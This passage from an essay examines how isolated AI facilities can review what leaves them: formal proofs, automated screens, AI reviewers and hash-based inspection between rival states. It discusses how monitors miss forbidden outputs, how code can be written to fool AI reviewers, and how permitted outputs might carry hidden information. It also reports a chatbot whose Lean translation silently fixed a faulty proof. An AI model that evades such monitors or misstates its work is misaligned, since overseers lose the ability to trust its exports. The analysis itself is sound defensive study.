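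A short answer can also mislead. An evaluation might return "pass" because someone tested last month's version of the model. The form should therefore include the model's hash and the version of the test, so that a program can compare both with the request.

### Output that a program can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A model might need hours to work out a maintenance schedule for 5,000 machines, while a program of a few dozen lines can confirm that no technician has two jobs at once. On that point, the reviewer then has to trust only the short program, not the model.

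Mathematical proofs are the most developed case. People or models can write a proof in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Without such a check, someone who knows the field has to read the proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

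AI models can produce a lot for people to read. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, after giving it about 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

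In August, OpenAI released ten results that ran to 249 pages, about 25 pages each. If the October manuscripts are similar in length and a page of proof takes half an hour to read, each manuscript would take about 12 hours. Reading all 722 would take one mathematician nearly seven years. Even the list of summaries ran to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called going through it overwhelming, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

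A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised another 14. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error. Either way, the check came after the release, which would be too late for an isolated facility.

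Only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to rely on formal checks, since few kinds of work suit them better than mathematics. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be right or fixable but was worried about the unformalised majority. Formalising also takes effort. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people at the company helped to write the Lean versions of the August results.

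### What people still have to judge about a checked proof

Lean verifies that the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions. A program can also confirm that the file contains no added assumptions and no "sorry", the keyword that marks an unproved step. Quartz (2026) reported that the August files contained none.

A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Suppose a company wants proof that its scheduling software never gives two users the same machine at the same time. If the formal statement accidentally covers only users in the same building, Lean will accept a valid proof of it, but the software may still give the same machine to two users in different buildings. A careful reader could catch this mistake in one line of the statement, even if the proof were 1,000 pages long.

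The written explanation may also differ from what the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to translate the argument into Lean, it returned a correct proof using the right factorisation. The Lean check therefore succeeded even though the written argument was wrong.

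Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The bound in one of the paper's lemmas needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the bound in the corresponding Lean code needs five, so the code proves something weaker. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

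How much this matters depends on what the recipient will use. Someone who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean version after reading the formal statement and its definitions, but someone who plans to build on a lemma from the paper has to check that lemma separately. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. That rules out a perfect automatic translator, but an expert can still check an individual statement.

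A formal check also does not show whether a result is new or worth having. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and just one formally verified, Infobae reports. A formal check does not help people understand a result either. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes mathematicians who believe the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof is correct but have learned very little from it.

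OpenAI was more cautious with a later result, on the theory physicists use to describe fundamental particles. The company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Hindustan Times criticises the secrecy, which is a reasonable objection for a scientific claim. For an isolated facility, holding the file until someone has checked it is the right default, but at half an hour a page, a reviewer working six hours a day would need about 96 days to read this one.

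An isolated facility can avoid much of this work by having an expert write the formal statement before the model starts. The model then has to prove exactly that statement, so nobody has to work out afterwards what it proved. The facility can run the checker inside and export only the statement and the result. The reviewer reads perhaps a page and decides whether the theorem itself is secret. But people outside cannot repeat the check, so they have to trust the facility's computers and staff. If they insist on the full proof, reviewers must again judge a long file they may not be able to follow.

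A program can check a proof or a schedule, but most exports can't be checked this way. Nobody can write a formal statement of "this report contains no research secrets", for example.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

For ordinary text, a facility can have a program screen everything and send people only what it flags. Suppose a model answers 100,000 outside requests a day, and the answers leave in batches. If each answer takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all would require nearly 1,400 people working six hours a day. If the program flags 1 per cent, 14 people can review those 1,000 answers.

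The other 99,000 answers leave without anyone having read them. Suppose 20 of the day's answers are forbidden, and reviewers miss 20 per cent of the forbidden answers they read:

| Share of forbidden answers the screen flags | Pass unread | Reviewers miss | Total released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 4 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 12 |

With the middle screen, even perfect reviewers would let out four forbidden answers a day, or about 1,460 a year, because the screen would not flag them. Having a second person read everything flagged would require 14 more people. If the two readers share six-tenths of their misses, as the hospital data suggested, the second reading would stop only about one more forbidden answer a day. Improving the screen so that it flags 95 per cent of forbidden answers instead of 80 would stop more than two more a day without extra staff, provided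 it still flagged only 1,000 answers in total.

The screen makes the reviewers' job a little easier. Forbidden answers make up 1.6 per cent of what it flags, compared with 0.02 per cent of all answers, so reviewers are less likely to stop expecting them. But 984 of the 1,000 flagged answers are harmless, and somebody is waiting for each of them, so a sensitive screen is a bigger problem here than for training data. A setting that flags 3 per cent of answers would need 42 reviewers.

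Checking a random sample of the answers that passed is worthwhile but slow to reveal problems. If reviewers also read 500 of the 99,000 passed answers each day, they have about a 2 per cent chance of finding one of the four forbidden ones. Over 100 days they would expect to find two. Seeded tests are much faster, because staff can run 10,000 test items through a copy of the screening program overnight. The tests should include forbidden answers written by the facility's own model, since the screen may be worse at catching answers in that model's style than in the testers'.

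Without such tests, a low flag rate could mean that the answers are safe or that the screen is poor. A program that misses one kind of secret will usually keep missing it until someone changes the program.

### AI reviewers

A language model can read everything that a simpler screen passes. If the 99,000 answers average 500 tokens each, reading them at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens would cost about $250 a day. The model can also recognise a secret in unfamiliar wording, which a keyword search cannot.

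When Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT that they were worried about one lemma in the Navier–Stokes proof and asked it to look for discrepancies, it pointed out the missing derivative in under three and a half minutes, with page and line numbers. An expert would probably need far longer to find the same place in thousands of lines of code. But the same chatbot had corrected the faulty school-level proof when asked to translate it, so it seems safer to ask an AI reviewer a narrow question, such as whether any sentence describes how the training data was mixed, and to have it quote the sentence so that a person can check it in seconds.

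A facility cannot use these examples to estimate how often an AI reviewer misses something, because the researchers chose them to make a point. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about one of the company's high-profile October results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". So a model does not automatically approve the work of another model from the same company, but one answer is not enough to show how often such verdicts are right.

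The reviewing model may have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the text. If they were trained on similar data, both may accept the same bad argument or overlook the same security flaw. The second reading would then add little, as with two people who miss mostly the same things. Using a model from another developer should help, although it may have been trained on much of the same text. Giving both models the same seeded tests can measure how much their misses overlap, as it does for people.

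The text can also influence the reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues list code written to fool AI reviewers as a threat. Human reviewers can be misled too, but an attacker with a copy of the AI reviewer can practise on it unnoticed.

Both objections are much less serious if the AI reviewer can stop an export but never approve one, because it can then only add to what people and simpler programs catch. But if it wrongly stops 1 per cent of the 99,000 answers, human reviewers have another 990 to read and the facility needs about 14 more people.

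People may also start to rely on the AI reviewer. At the software company He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as AI review spread, although the growing volume of code may explain the decline. A facility should still compare its human reviewers' miss rates before and after it introduces an AI reviewer, and hide the AI's verdict from them until they have recorded their own.

### How much to automate

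Security specialists disagree about how much of this reading people should do. US classified practice involves a person in every release to a less classified system, and DCSA wants an expert to read each one in full. The case for this is that a leak is permanent and a person who has to sign for a release has a reason to be careful. The workload is manageable because such transfers are supposed to be rare.

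The SL5 draft requires human review mainly for imports that a program has flagged. For exports from the Weight Enclaves, it relies on the bandwidth cap, supported by monitoring, and does not require anyone to read the data. This fits a design in which most traffic stays on the protected network. The draft is also a partial set of rules that later versions will combine with existing government requirements, so it is not a deliberate rejection of human review at the outer boundary.

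Cankaya goes furthest, arguing that manual inspection "should be eliminated where possible" for reasons of confidentiality and scale. The proposal is meant for verifying an agreement between rival states. Even sparse random sampling would mean screening millions of computing jobs a day, and an inspector might work for the other side, so letting him read a file would be a leak. Cankaya still wants people to guard the buildings and inspect the equipment.

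Much of the disagreement comes from these different settings. A company whose own vetted expert reads a two-page summary does not have Cankaya's confidentiality problem, and a state checking millions of jobs can't copy DCSA. But people also disagree about whether a person's approval is worth much once the volume grows. Human review has decades of practice and clear responsibility behind it, but its supporters have no published miss rate to cite. Those who favor automation can show that people cannot read everything, but this doesn't prove that their programs catch enough.

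I would have a person read every piece of prose or code that leaves for the open world while the total is a few hundred pages a day. If it grows to thousands of items, reviewers who must sign for each one will probably sign without reading. The facility should then move as much as it can into fixed forms and state openly which exports no person has read.

The table applies these methods to exports bound for an ordinary office network.

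| Output | Method | What people still do | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault and status reports | Fixed fields, checked by a program | Approve the form; read the cases marked for discussion | Something important has no field |
| Evaluation result | Pass or fail, with the model's hash and the test version | Confirm that it was the right test | A correct answer to the wrong question |
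| Short research answer | Reasoning stripped out; length limit | Read every word | The missing context changes the meaning |
| 40-page report | Replace with a two-page summary where possible; an AI reviewer may stop it | Read everything that leaves; compare some summaries with the full report | The summary leaves out the problem |
| Code change | Tests, scanners and narrow questions to an AI reviewer | Read every changed line | A subtle flaw looks like normal code |
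| Mathematical proof | Formal check inside; export the statement and result | Read the statement and its definitions; decide whether the theorem is secret | The statement does not say what people meant |
| 100,000 routine answers a day | Automatic screen, then an AI reviewer on what passes | Read what either one flags; run seeded tests | Whatever both miss leaves unread |

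## Inspection between states that do not trust each other

Suppose two rival states agree that their large AI facilities will run only approved models, and State B wants to check a facility in State A. If State B sends an expert to read the facility's records, State A has to assume that she will remember what she reads and report it at home. But she sees only the records that State A shows her, and State A could have prepared a harmless set for the visit. The visit could therefore reveal real secrets while giving State B little evidence that the facility runs only approved models.

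A company that reviews its own exports is in a much easier position, because it employs the reviewer and can check that the file she receives is the one its model wrote.

### Why missiles were easier to check

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's factories for up to 13 years. American inspectors watched the plant at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled its SS-20 missiles, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

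An SS-20 was about 16 metres long, so the Americans could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile or a large part of one. They did not need to enter the factory or understand how a missile worked.

Inspection was harder when a banned missile resembled a permitted one. Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and one of its stages looked much like a stage of the banned SS-20. The Americans therefore X-rayed part of each missile inside its canister, which revealed more than external measurements would. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nuclear inspectors have also used less intrusive methods, such as weighing a covered object or measuring it from outside.

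Inspectors who check data have none of these advantages:

- A banned model can fit on a memory card, so they cannot ignore small objects.
- Copying a model leaves the original in place, so counting what remains in the building does not show whether a copy has left.
- To tell an approved model's answer from a banned model's, somebody or something has to examine the content, which may be secret.
- A missile factory ships a few missiles a day at most. In an example from Cankaya's working draft, a fleet of 200,000 AI chips answers about 17 billion requests a day.

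AI chips are more like missiles, because people can count them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Much of the technology for checking AI agreements does not exist yet, and they argue that physical access can often substitute for it.

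Harack and colleagues think such visits would reveal little beyond what the inspector is there to see, which is the data centre's layout, hardware and connections. They advise states to keep military equipment in other buildings so that inspectors don't see it. Because there are millions of AI chips in the world, they consider frequent full inspections infeasible. They propose that people check all the hardware at the start, then recheck small parts of it after maintenance, at random, or when the other state asks.

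Counting chips also does not show what the chips are computing.

### Hashing first and checking later

Cankaya's proposal deals with the computing itself. The facility owner has to commit to a record of everything that crosses the boundary before knowing which parts the other state will check. Applied to the example, it works as follows:

1. A device called a network tap sits on the link between State A's AI computers and the outside. When a request arrives and the model answers, the tap sees both as part of one stream of traffic. It does not interpret the content.

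2. The tap computes hashes of small groups of network packets and sends out only the hashes. An optical splitter, which is little more than fused glass fibres, gives both states the same copy. State A recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.

3. State A keeps the original data, or whatever it needs to reproduce the data exactly. It also keeps a list of what the hashes stand for, such as an answer to a particular request or a file download. State B cannot read the data from the hashes, but State A can no longer alter the data without causing a mismatch.

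4. At any later time, State B picks some of the hashes at random and challenges State A to produce the data behind them. The challenge goes to a guarded room inside State A's facility, over a link that carries data only inwards.

5. State A supplies the data to three separate computer systems in the room. One is a system that State A trusts, one is a system that State B trusts, and a third party provides the other. Each system checks the data against the hashes.

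6. Each system then runs the declared model again on the recorded request and compares the new answer with the recorded one. The fast chips that do the rerun never receive the recorded answer, so a compromised chip cannot simply copy it.

7. Software checks the work against the agreed rules, for example whether the model was on the approved list and whether the answer helped with a banned use.

8. If the three systems agree, a minimal result leaves the room and both states see it. If everything passed, the result might be just the hashes that State B asked about. If something failed, it might point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

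State A fails the challenge if it cannot produce the data or the data does not match its hash. A rerun that gives a different answer leads to an investigation, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the three systems disagree with one another, no result leaves the room and the disagreement needs investigating.

In this design, State B never receives the data, and State A cannot prepare a special set of records for the inspection. Cankaya describes both the monitored AI computers and the checking room as air-gapped, but neither is strictly isolated, because the computers serve users over the tapped link and the room has one-way links for challenges and results.

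Couriers could probably replace the room's two links, although Cankaya does not suggest it. A list of 3,200 challenges takes up about 100 kilobytes at 32 bytes per hash, and State B can usually wait a day for the result. Two people, one from each state, could carry the list in on a write-once disc and bring the result out on a printed sheet. If the sheet contained only the hashes and the word "passed", both people could read it before it left the room.

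The idea of showing inspectors a verdict instead of the evidence comes from nuclear arms control. Cankaya cites a system called CIVET, which analyses radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only a go or no-go result. Researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The proposal therefore uses separate computers, each trusted by one party, and compares their results.

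### What people still do

Cankaya objects to manual inspection because of the number of workloads and because of confidentiality. Spending five minutes on each of a million workloads a day would require about 14,000 inspectors working six hours a day.

The confidentiality objection to human inspection seems stronger than the objection about numbers. Cankaya's own statistics suggest that sampling becomes useful at hundreds to thousands of checks per audit. At five minutes each, about 45 people could do 3,200 checks in a day, which two governments could staff. But those 45 foreign inspectors would know what was in 3,200 private files. They also could not tell from reading a file which model had written it, so they would still need the computers to rerun the work.

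People would instead look after the physical conditions that the computers depend on. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of:

- who enters and leaves the data centre, and which devices they touch;
- the cabling of the taps and sensors;
- the perimeter of the site;
- radio and sound signals from the servers, using sensors that send State B nothing except an alarm.

Inspectors would also examine random samples of the optical splitters, the one-way links and any tamper-evident seals. They can check a splitter under a microscope, or replace it with a spare and take the original to a laboratory. Computer chips are harder to check, because researchers have altered them in ways that are almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Under Cankaya's rules, each state therefore continues to distrust chips it did not make itself, however carefully it has inspected them.

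The inspectors are a risk too, since State B could recruit or plant them. State A could require teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. This is similar to two-person integrity, except that the people may be working for different governments.

### What 3,200 challenges can find

The figure of 3,200 comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the network tap. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have about a 96 per cent chance of hitting at least one of them. The chance depends on the share of records that are false, not the total number of records, so a larger facility does not need more challenges.

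Random sampling looked hopeless under this same formula for finding 250 poisoned documents among 100 million. It works better here because a state, unlike an attacker who poisons data, usually has to cheat on a large scale to gain much. Even so, 0.1 per cent of 17 billion requests a day is 17 million, and a state could do a lot of harm with far fewer.

| Share of records that are false | False records a day, out of 17 billion | Chance of a hit in one day | Chance of a hit in a year |
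|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17 million | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1.7 million | 27% | Almost 100% |
| 0.0001% | 17,000 | 0.3% | 69% |

The last column assumes 3,200 new challenges every day and the same rate of cheating all year. This column matters because State A has to stay hidden the whole time. Cankaya assumes that a state will not cheat if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain. A 69 per cent chance might deter a state that would face heavy sanctions, but not one that expects a decisive military advantage.

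All these figures assume that a check detects every false record it examines. That is reasonable when the check compares hashes, but much less so when software has to judge whether a piece of text is for a banned use. If the software detected only one in ten of the banned uses it examined, the 96 per cent in the first row would fall to 27 per cent. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could make these judgements, but lists their reliability against deliberate deception as an open question.

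False alarms could also damage the agreement, because a random hardware error can make an honest record fail. If one honest check in 10,000 failed, State B would see a false alarm about every three days. State A could then pass off real cheating as a malfunction, and if State B treated every malfunction as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure typical faults beforehand and agree on a procedure that reveals more information step by step until they know the cause, but the draft does not yet contain that procedure.

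Nobody has yet tested the full design of the tap in hardware, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design depends on the tapped links being the only way out of the facility, and it does not cover the physical guarding needed to ensure this. It is meant to stop the results of forbidden computing from leaving, and does not directly prevent the computing itself. The team considers the main unsolved problem to be that permitted outputs could still carry some hidden information.

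Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually replace the checking room. Such a proof lets State A show that a computation followed a stated rule without revealing the private data behind it. Using published measurements for a fairly small language model, Cankaya calculates that one AI chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. If 100 of the fleet's 200,000 chips produced proofs, a day without failures would show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.028 per cent of computations broke the rule. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips to produce the same number of proofs, if the measured trend continues that far. Cankaya treats these proofs as a backup plan until they mature.

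### When a person has to judge the content

Some cases may be too unclear for software to judge, so Harack and colleagues consider letting human assessors examine code, data or models in a tightly controlled building. Assessors could do checks for which no automated test exists yet, or investigate when an automated test finds something odd. The inspecting state would also trust a person's judgement somewhat more than a purely automated one.

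Human inspection is difficult because nobody can wipe an assessor's memory. In one version of the proposal, the assessor sees only material the owner has agreed to show, then sends both states one bit per judgement, compliant or not. Afterwards she might accept a ban on working for any state or major AI company for some years. In the extreme case, she would live and work at an isolated site for years. Few qualified people would accept that, so assessors would probably be scarce.

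Human inspectors would be most useful on short documents. Harack and colleagues doubt that an inspector could learn much from a huge training set or a finished model that her software had not already found. A plan for how a facility will use a model is short enough for her to follow its reasoning. Microsoft and Huawei have set some precedent for this kind of access by letting governments examine their source code in controlled rooms.

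The proposals differ on where the checking should happen. Harack and colleagues favour a neutral data centre that both states build, guard and inspect. The owner would send it encrypted data, and neither state could see the data during the checks. Cankaya wants confidential data to stay in the owner's facility, even when encrypted. This avoids sending secrets abroad but requires a guarded room at every site, and Cankaya concedes that each extra room is another place where something could leak. A neutral centre is easier to guard, but a single breach could expose data from many facilities.

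Researchers also differ on how far sealed hardware could replace guards. Harack and colleagues describe tamper-resistant enclosures around AI chips as a more speculative option that might work without outside monitoring. Cankaya expects no enclosure to fully withstand a highly capable state in the near future, and so still calls for guards and cameras.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to avoid some of these judgements. A facility could connect its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Text answers would still get out, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. The SL5 draft also caps bandwidth, but its purpose is to protect the weights from theft. Inspectors would need physical access to confirm the limit on links between groups, but they would not have to see any code. This limit would not help enforce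 a rule about what people use the model for.

### Several independent checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states will want several methods that can fail separately. Their working paper, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. It describes six layers, three technical and three based on people:

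| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip did | States may not trust the supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A comparison of traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems; needs trusted computers for the analysis |
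| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence that does not depend on the other state's cooperation | Hard for third parties to verify |

Baker and colleagues think that, without substantial further research, a state could probably get around the technical layers. The other three layers are available sooner because they need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. They also use people differently from manual inspection. A whistleblower, for example, already knows the facility's secrets and only has to reveal the violation, so no foreign inspector has to read the files to find it.

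### Work at sites that nobody has declared

Taps, gates and checking rooms work only at facilities that the inspecting state knows about. This is a particular problem for an agreement that restricts research, because research can need very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight leading AI chips, or the equivalent, for about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models. Eight chips are far too few to find by satellite. Testing ideas at full scale takes much more computing, so a secret laboratory might eventually have to use a larger site that inspectors monitor.

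At declared organisations, Scher would rely mainly on automated review of code and model use, and involve people only when necessary. The software could flag a forbidden training method in a program without showing the program to an inspector. Scher also lists full-time resident auditors among 28 possible mechanisms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident auditor at an AI company would notice more than a visitor, but would also learn many more of the company's secrets.

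Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence work are the most promising ways to find them. If either produced a lead, inspectors would need the right to visit the site quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection that the inspected state cannot refuse, but no member has ever requested one.
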